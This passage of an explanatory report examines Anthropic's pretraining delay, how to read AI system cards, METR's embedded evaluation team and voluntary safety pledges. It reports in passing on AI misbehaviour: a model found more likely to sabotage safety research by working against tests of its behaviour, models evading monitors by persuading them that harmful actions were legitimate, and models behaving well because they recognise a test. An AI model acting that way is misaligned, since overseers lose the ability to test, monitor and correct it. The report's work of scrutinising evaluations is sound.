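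| Start pretraining the next model later | At least six weeks; longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January | Under way |
| Pause general releases of new frontier models | Until the misuse classifiers improve | Begun "recently" |
| Limit employees' use of one frontier model | No length given | Already done |
| Keep each new frontier model out of research on improving later models | 14 days after training | Planned "as an experiment" |
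| Move technical staff to safety and security work | Indefinite for the first few dozen | More than 100 others moving |

Little of this is a promise that Anthropic could later break. The announcement of the training delay mostly reported a decision already in effect. Any extension depends on whether Anthropic is satisfied, and Amodei named no level of security or alignment that outsiders could check in January. In describing the release pause, he did not say which launches moved or whether the pause began before or after Fable 5.2 went on sale. He described all the steps as a start that "we hope to formalize over time". The 14-day rule is the most definite, since a researcher who used a new model too early would clearly have broken it, but Anthropic can end an experiment whenever it likes.

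### What the delay cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic leads by three months, six weeks is half its lead. Six weeks may also be more than the whole lead. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) predicted the day before the essay was published that the company would end up with less than a month to spare.

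But a company that delays loses its lead only if its competitors keep going. OpenAI had paused some of its own training that autumn. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thought Chinese companies were also falling behind, because American companies had made it harder to train new models on their models' output. If he is right, a delay in November was less risky for Anthropic than it would have been a year earlier.

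The lost revenue can only be estimated roughly. An analyst expected Anthropic's annualized revenue to grow by about 10% in November, from $81 billion at the end of October, according to 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a Chinese market report. If growth continued at that pace and depended entirely on new models, a six-week delay would leave revenue about 12% lower than it would have been, or roughly $10 billion a year at the company's present size. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic also finds new customers for its existing models. It would lose nothing until the date the delayed model would have gone on sale.

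The staff moves may be better evidence of Anthropic's priorities. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of technical employees in recent months, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Another 100 or more were to follow, including several senior leaders. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and at that rate 100 people cost $40 million a year, which is trivial for a company of this size. The greater loss is the work they would have done on the next model, because experienced researchers are hard to replace.

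Some of these measures would also appeal to a company that cared only about money. A competitor that stole the weights would get Anthropic's most valuable asset for almost nothing, so better security protects the business as well as the public. Better alignment makes a model more useful to customers. In the table's terms, these benefits lower the cost of the delay for careless companies too, and a signal is informative because of the gap between the two costs.

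### The rise in the share price

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, Nolan reported. They closed at $106.45, up 15.9%. Based on the market value that 金融界 gave that morning, the day's gain was worth about $190 billion. If the delay caused even a tenth of that gain, shareholders gained more than the company would lose in a year by the estimate above.

The delay probably caused little of the rise. The shares had already gained 10.98% on the previous trading day, before the essay came out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) called that day their best since the listing. They were recovering from a low of $73.85 the week before (AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026), well under the $83 that the first buyers had paid. The market as a whole also rose on 30 November,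 but far too little to explain the jump. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) put the Nasdaq Composite up 1.45%.

Rumours about Anthropic could also have raised the share price. About 15 minutes after trading began, 金融界 attributed a rise of almost 9% to rumours of better revenue than expected in November and did not mention the delay. Nolan described weekend rumours that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts were sceptical, but on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Investors who believed the encryption rumours on 30 November could have bought the shares because Anthropic's technology looked stronger than they had thought.

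One day's price cannot separate these causes. It does rule out the idea that the delay frightened investors badly enough to outweigh everything else.

### Whether a rewarded delay is still a costly signal

A delay can still be a signal when the company is rewarded for it. Spence's condition requires a reward, since the careful company in the table delays partly because it ends up 60 ahead. But the signal fails if the reward is too large. If investors and customers valued a delay at 130 instead of 100, the careless company would come out 10 ahead and would delay too. People could then no longer use a delay to tell the two kinds of company apart.

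Amodei would probably welcome that outcome. His "Race to the Top" strategy uses "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices across the industry. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always become more interested in it. If investors reward safety delays, more companies will delay, and the public may be safer even if some of them do it only for the money. But the better this works, the less readers can infer from a delay about any one company's character, so Anthropic cannot easily argue both that the market rewards caution and that its own caution proves unusual virtue.

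What Anthropic expected when it decided on the delay also matters, because a company can't act for a reward it doesn't foresee. A newly listed company might reasonably have feared that news of a delay would lower its share price. But Anthropic had already received the $81 billion when Amodei announced the delay, so a fall would have hurt shareholders, including employees, more than the company's bank balance. Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had decided "recently". If it decided before the listing, publishing the essay afterwards kept the news from the first buyers unless the company told them some other way. If it decided after the listing, it risked lowering the price of shares that were already trading.

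The delay proves least if Anthropic was going to start pretraining in January anyway. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, raised this possibility and asked whether anyone could tell if the delay was safety-washing. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and need its computers for the later stages of their training. In that case it gave up nothing by delaying, and a careless company with the same schedule could have made the same announcement. The encryption findings suggest another reason for the delay, although Amodei did not connect the two. If Anthropic already had the findings in November, it obviously needed to guard its models better, whether or not it cared about safety.

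Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that such a public false claim would be an egregious deception and that somebody inside would expose it. The risk of exposure gives some protection against an outright lie, but less against a flattering description that is true, because if the delay really happened, employees have no false claim to expose. Anthropic could settle most of the doubt by publishing the schedule it had before the decision and saying what its computers did during the six weeks, or by having the evaluators now working inside the company confirm both.

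CA23 raises another version of this doubt, arguing that Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to spend its lead on alignment research, then continue. If so, the delay was sincere and always part of the plan. It would distinguish Anthropic from a company that never intended to pause, but it would not show that Anthropic was willing to lose the race. January may provide better evidence. If a competitor releases a stronger model and Anthropic still extends the delay because its security is not ready, it will give up much more, and few careless companies would do the same.

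### The critics and Amodei's replies

Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, published his criticism five days after the September essay. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. In his view, Amodei has consistently called only for rules that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as making competitors adopt tests it already uses.

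Karpf also observed that readers will see the essay as responsible leadership if they trust Amodei and as salesmanship if they don't. Cheap talk has this effect because a responsible company and one that only wants sales would both send the same message, which gives readers no reason to change their opinions.

The November essay partly answers Karpf. By then Anthropic had acted, bringing in the evaluators it had promised and moving staff. Amodei also took positions on the law that don't obviously favour his company. He wants a federal bill to leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that obeying such a law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. An executive seeking only convenient rules would have asked for the opposite on both points. But Karpf is still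 right that Anthropic can change its voluntary measures whenever it likes.

Safety researchers, many of them former allies of the company, have criticized it more harshly. Nolan reported that several prominent ones had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on the practice. Coxon, the engineer who had resigned in September, spoke to them.

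The 14-day rule is Anthropic's response to that worry. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, was not impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then postpone disaster by 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposal to driving at 50 km/h instead of 90 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. Häggström assumes that the extra days would only delay disaster, whereas Amodei wants to use them to make the models safer. But the calculation does show how small the rule is compared with the danger Amodei himself describes.

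Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before companies may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt this wait unilaterally. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment, but Anthropic has so far committed to a training delay of six weeks.

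He answers that an industry-wide slowdown differs from a unilateral one. If Anthropic stopped, he argues, less careful companies or authoritarian states would build the technology first, and Anthropic would lose its influence over the rest of the industry. RogerDearnaley put numbers on this argument. Someone who thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic stays in front, and a 60% chance if anyone else leads, should not want Anthropic to stop alone. The conclusion follows from those figures, but they are his guesses, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to favour guesses like them because it benefits from the conclusion. Häggström rejects this whole approach and thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

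Amodei also says that "at many points" Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short run. He writes that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. He also thinks the standard Anthropic is trying to lead the industry to is still "woefully inadequate". A company can use a costly signal to prove that it is more careful than its competitors and still not be careful enough.

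## How to read a system card, and what outside evaluators add

Whether a company was careful enough with a model depends on its reasons for releasing it, and the system card contains most of the reasons it makes public. A sound card lets readers follow each step of the company's argument: the test result, its comparison with a capability threshold, the safeguards added because the threshold required them, what the company still did not know, and the decision to release. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, looked for these steps in eight release documents and their companion frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. An outsider could reconstruct the argument from the stronger documents, but readers of the weaker ones had to trust the company where they most needed to check it. This is one scholar's judgement, but anyone can look for the same steps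 in a card.

### From the test to the decision

A test measures one version of a model under particular conditions, which affect the score and which a company may not report. For example, a model that refuses questions about viruses will score badly on a virology test whether or not it knows the answers. In its card for o1, an early reasoning model, OpenAI warned that it had tested a near-final version. It also described its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more ability. Readers should look for the version tested, the tools and time the model had, and whether the testers had turned off its refusals.

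A test should also resemble the danger it is meant to measure. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that around 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were sets of closed questions marked by a computer. Such questions are very different from laboratory work, but outsiders can compare the scores across companies and usually see sample questions. For the other kinds of test, Epoch AI found that the companies gave too little information for anyone to interpret the results.

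A result is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, especially when the company reports no failures. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of runs. Its chance of getting through 100 independent runs without a failure is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. A clean record over 100 runs therefore can't confidently rule out a failure rate of 3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in a million uses. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target is stronger evidence if it is based on thousands of runs rather than fifty. Even with thousands of runs, the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

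Comparing a result with a threshold is useful only if a different result would have led the company to act differently. Many readers will remember the label a company gives its model but forget how the company chose it. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-4o's overall risk "medium" because its highest score, for persuasion, was medium. Readers should look for what score would have changed the label, and for what the company does when a result is unclear. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic distinguished between results that rule out a dangerous ability, results that establish it, and results in between.

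Once a company relies on safeguards, the model's test scores matter less than how well the safeguards work. In its report on the model Muse Spark, Meta judged that the model's abilities in chemistry and biology had probably reached the company's high-risk category, and that several layers of safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Samadi valued that Meta separated the two judgements, because this lets readers ask whether the second is justified. To answer that, readers need to know who tried to defeat the safeguards, how long they spent and how often they succeeded.

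Almost every system card lists limitations, but a general list doesn't commit the company to anything. A doubt is more informative if it changed what the company did. For example, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections, so it applied them. If a company admits that its tests may understate a model's abilities but proceeds as if they don't, the admission is mainly a disclaimer.

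The decision to release a model is usually the least visible step. Ideally, a company would name who made it, list the test results that person had at the time, and record any disagreement. Publishing even just the test dates would help, as the dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most advanced coding model so far. Gallagher reports that it was the first model OpenAI had classified as High capability in cybersecurity. The early steps of the argument are easy to find, because OpenAI had tested the model for hacking ability and concluded that it had reached a named threshold.

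According to Gallagher, the High rating should have triggered misalignment safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which protect against a model acting against its developer's intentions rather than a customer misusing it. In the card's introduction, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards", and most readers would assume it had done what the framework required. On page 29, it acknowledged that the measures it had taken might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Both statements can be true, since a company can activate some safeguards without activating all the required ones, but anyone who read only the introduction would have missed the possible shortfall.

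OpenAI argued in its defence that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that the misalignment safeguards were meant only for a model that also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to work through long tasks without human help. The distinction makes some sense, because a model that is good at hacking but loses track of long plans is less likely to sabotage its developer than one that is good at hacking and can follow a long plan.

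Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. If they are right, the High cybersecurity rating alone required the safeguards, and OpenAI broke its own rule.

OpenAI's interpretation has another weakness. The company said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, so a rule that applies only after a model has shown this ability may take effect too late. The model could have the ability for some time before anyone establishes it. When Anthropic had a similar doubt about Opus 4, it chose more protection. OpenAI could reasonably have relied on indirect evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, but the release then depended on that evidence, so readers should examine it more closely than the hacking scores.

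The decision to release depended on what OpenAI's own rule meant, and OpenAI was the one to interpret it. Its Safety Advisory Group rules on ambiguous cases, and Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a release. OpenAI had published the framework ten months earlier and could have clarified it before the launch. Critics could then have judged the clarification as a change to the framework. OpenAI deserves some credit for page 29, because the gap would have been much harder for outsiders to notice without it. Readers can find similar passages in other cards by searching for the name of the company's safety framework and comparing each mention with the introduction.

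### What comparisons of cards have found

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed how open the companies were, how they reported their results and whether outsiders could check those results, but did not test the models.

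Outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal testing software, private methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. The researchers found similar practices at the other companies. They thought Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which happens when a model has seen test questions during training. But they found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

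Simula's most serious criticism was that Anthropic had reported worsening results quietly in its system card, beneath a reassuring headline. Britain's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test its behaviour. The model had also become less resistant to prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, and worse at handling self-harm risks. Simula saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Readers also need the underlying rates to interpret a ratio such as "seven times", since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would be much less alarming than one from 10% to 70%.

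Simula also objected to a safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without notifying the user. Outside researchers who test the model without knowing about the safeguard may underestimate the model's capabilities.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave 13 AI developers scores out of 100 for how much they disclosed about subjects such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed the questions and added companies, so the fall does not prove that every company became more secretive. A high score does not prove that a model is safe either, because a company can describe a dangerous model thoroughly.

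Several groups have tried to standardise what companies report. *STREAM* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out what a model report should include about chemical and biological benchmarks, so that outsiders can judge how rigorous the tests were. The researchers consulted 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. In a draft that Samadi used as a yardstick, the American standards agency NIST asks evaluators to define what they want to measure before running a benchmark and to qualify the claims they make from it. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a similar format for reporting an evaluation's context, including its background, design choices and the reasons for them. It warns that technically rigorous evaluations can be "actively misleading" if the company reports them selectively. A standard format makes omissions easier to spot, but a company that wants to leave something out can decline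 to use it.

### What a long card can leave out

The Claude 4 card has 124 pages, and many later cards are longer. Samadi warns that length "can create its own opacity", because a thorough-looking document may give readers confidence before they understand its limits. A short card that points to a good separate report may serve them better. Google did this for Gemini 3 Pro, although people who see only the short card will miss most of the argument.

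Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says "we can't publicly share all the information relevant to our safety work". It explains that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Readers usually can't tell whether a particular omission protects the public or the company.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much the choice of what to publish can matter. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The private version also said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, which partly excuses the public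 wording. The evaluator METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may well have been true, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

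### Access, time, payment and freedom to publish

METR could make that criticism only because Anthropic had shown it the private report. Outside evaluators often see far less. The value of their opinion depends on what they can examine, how long they have, who pays them, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. The table compares five pieces of work on Anthropic. SecureBio, in the second row, is a research organisation that studies biological threats.

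| Evaluation | Access | Time | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | The model, with its reasoning visible; scores on 212 benchmarks; a questionnaire and an interview | 10 business days with the model | Anthropic could review and edit the summary; METR signed off the final text |
| SecureBio's pilot review of chemical and biological risks, July 2026 | The unredacted section of a risk report, 110 further pages, and answers to more than 70 questions | Two months | Anthropic could veto or redact |
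| METR's review of misalignment risks, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | A "relatively lightweight" review | Anthropic could veto or redact any part |
| METR's assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | 11 weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff | METR could publish its main conclusions; Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
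| METR's embedded team, from October 2026 | Roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Continuing | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions within set categories |

Readers most often see the short tests done before a release, because companies print the results in their system cards. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic and its own knowledge of earlier models, and used its own tests as a supplement. Anthropic then cited METR's work as consistent with its own low estimate of the risk from automated research. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both judgements drew on many of the same figures.

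Testers can also run out of sufficiently hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model made some poor choices in open-ended research, but METR could not establish a limit and concluded that it would need harder tasks. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it cautioned that it had not meant to verify whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policies. A reader who sees "tested by METR" in a card might easily assume that METR had checked this.

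An outside opinion can also be out of date by launch day. METR wrote its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before the model's release. By the time these observations appeared, METR (2026) had completed its longer study of Anthropic's research and referred readers to that study for its broader understanding.

Payment is a smaller problem with METR than with many auditors. METR states on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from the staff of the leading ones. However, it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies charge for using their models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR uses these tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

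Accenture, a consulting firm that will also evaluate Anthropic's models, has a different arrangement. Anthropic pays for its work directly, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, an article on a Japanese news site. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Anthropic's definition of independence requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but the people who run its AI evaluation business may not want to lose this one. Anthropic says a pooled fund or governments should eventually pay evaluators, but that neither source of funding exists yet.

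Evaluators also need to be able to return to check whether the problems they found were fixed. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research non-profit, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and found some. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which links to its own report on the exercise. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's word that those weaknesses were fixed.

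### METR's team inside Anthropic

In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators. He wanted them to verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's.

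The six-member METR team has company computers, office space and internal tools, with roughly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages employees to speak to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. A binding contract covers the team, which must keep its work separate from the rest of METR.

Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and the internal architecture of its models. According to 春夏冬, it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies and could leak it by accident, and because it rarely matters for assessing risk. When it does matter, staff can get approval to share it.

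Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing an analysis, but it can require METR to remove information in categories the two defined beforehand, such as passages that reproduce confidential intellectual property. Anthropic has the final say on what belongs in those categories. METR may state publicly what access it actually had and whether it thought a redaction was justified, so readers would have to learn from METR if Anthropic interpreted the categories too broadly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, who says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

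Anthropic ranks its evaluators in three levels. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what evaluators see and must approve what they publish. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is at the highest level, with more access but the same publication rights as the middle level. Anthropic's other evaluators are still at an early stage, with less access and less freedom to publish.

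Amodei and Anthropic compare the arrangement with bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the comparison is badly wrong because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client would often have to withdraw from the audit.

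Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms. The lack of a veto answers part of the objection, because METR can publish bad news while the arrangement lasts, but the point about revocation still stands. In Bovens's terms, METR is a forum that can question and judge Anthropic, but any consequences must come from customers, investors or governments that read what METR writes.

### What METR has published so far

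Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report. The evaluators explained that they had agreed to the work earlier and did not have the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the evaluators did not change any conclusions during the publication review.

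The outside evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They did not think Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk if there had been one. They criticised the test Anthropic used to estimate whether a model could evade its monitoring, because it missed tactics seen in later incidents, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate.

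The private version of the report also included examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, the evaluators thought that the monitoring was weaker than the public information suggested, and that two possible ways of sabotaging safety research were more likely. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had redacted. Anthropic had the right to block this fairly harsh review, and allowing it counts in the company's favour. However, one case is not enough to tell what Anthropic would do if an evaluator concluded that the risk was high.

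METR's first assessment with extensive access to Anthropic came out on 5 November. In it, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team agreed, but not everyone, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The published part of the evidence is a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on this score 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores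 may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The public data alone are therefore compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to a near tripling of the pace, and METR's preference for "about twice" depends partly on evidence it could not publish.

METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of two days may still have to wait for the training run. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training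 without human help, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still share its main conclusions and describe in a table what kinds of evidence it had seen. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it had announced in October. METR began the work in August, so the assessment is a poor test of the October terms.

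Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and making its models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. This is a considerable loss, because the split would show outsiders how much the company puts into safety. METR disclosed two pressures on itself. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

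On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask why it had redacted the report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

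Her reason has merit beyond self-interest. If the omitted details explain how to build more powerful AI faster, publishing them could shorten the time everyone has to make it safe. But this is a stronger argument against publishing the details than against sharing them with a parliamentary committee in a confidential briefing.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers should want to see the evidence even from an evaluator they trust completely, because the study of how people might lose control of AI is young and has no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine its developers. A financial auditor can check accounts against established rules, but an AI evaluator has to make judgements that other competent people might dispute, and those people need the data to dispute them usefully. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's reports on automated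 research illustrate this. In May, METR (2026) decided that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Readers could follow that criticism because METR described the survey's faults.

A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's judgement without making the secrets public. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators at the highest level, each publishing its own analysis. Their agreement would be most convincing if they had different funders and few friends in common with METR or Anthropic.

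## Whether companies have kept their voluntary pledges

METR can work inside Anthropic only while Anthropic allows it. AI companies have also promised governments that they would let outsiders test their models, publish the results and guard the models against theft. Breaking these voluntary pledges carries no legal penalty, but the text is public, so anyone can compare it with what the companies did next. Leading companies made three sets of pledges between 2023 and 2026, but researchers have found it hard to tell which ones they kept.

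### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models by trying to make them do harm, known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect their model weights
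- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- do research on risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) noted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the scope of these promises changed between July and September. The July text covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Under a literal reading, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader had promised little about its models. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

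At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then, and Gallagher reported that its fuller version came six months late. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and measures its own risks, so an outsider could hardly ever prove a breach.

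On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers a company should have under the accord: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

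| Pledge | A promise outsiders can check | A promise they can hardly check |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | To "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which pay people for reporting flaws | To limit access to model weights to "those whose job function requires it" |
| Seoul, 2024 | To publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | To stop if risks stay above the company's own thresholds |
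| White House accord, 2026 | To have an outside auditor and an independent board committee | To "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models |

Some pledges are precise, such as the one about access to model weights, but outsiders cannot see whether companies have kept them. Others are so loose that almost any act would fulfil them. In 2023, for example, the companies committed "generally" to protecting children and to "empowering trust and safety teams", without saying what would count as doing either.

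Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump expected the companies to enforce it themselves, telling reporters they were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left questions unanswered.

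Avani Desai (2026) raised one of those questions in *Schellman CEO*, complaining that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them, or agree to examine so little that a good report means nothing. Desai is right about this gap, although she runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would profit from stricter rules about who may do the work.

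Mascellino writes that the auditors report to the board committee, and he mentions no duty to publish their findings. Outsiders may therefore learn that an audit took place without learning its result. It will also be hard to tell whether the accord changed anything. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced 16 days after the accord, may well satisfy the requirement for an outside evaluator, but Amodei had promised it before the accord existed.

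### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

The 2023 White House commitments have had the most thorough check so far. Wang and colleagues split the text into 30 short excerpts, two to seven per commitment. They turned each excerpt into a yes-or-no question, called an indicator, and scored all 16 companies on it, giving 480 scores in total.

They accepted only evidence that the companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They collected blog posts, model cards, policies and technical reports by hand, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. For questions about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship.

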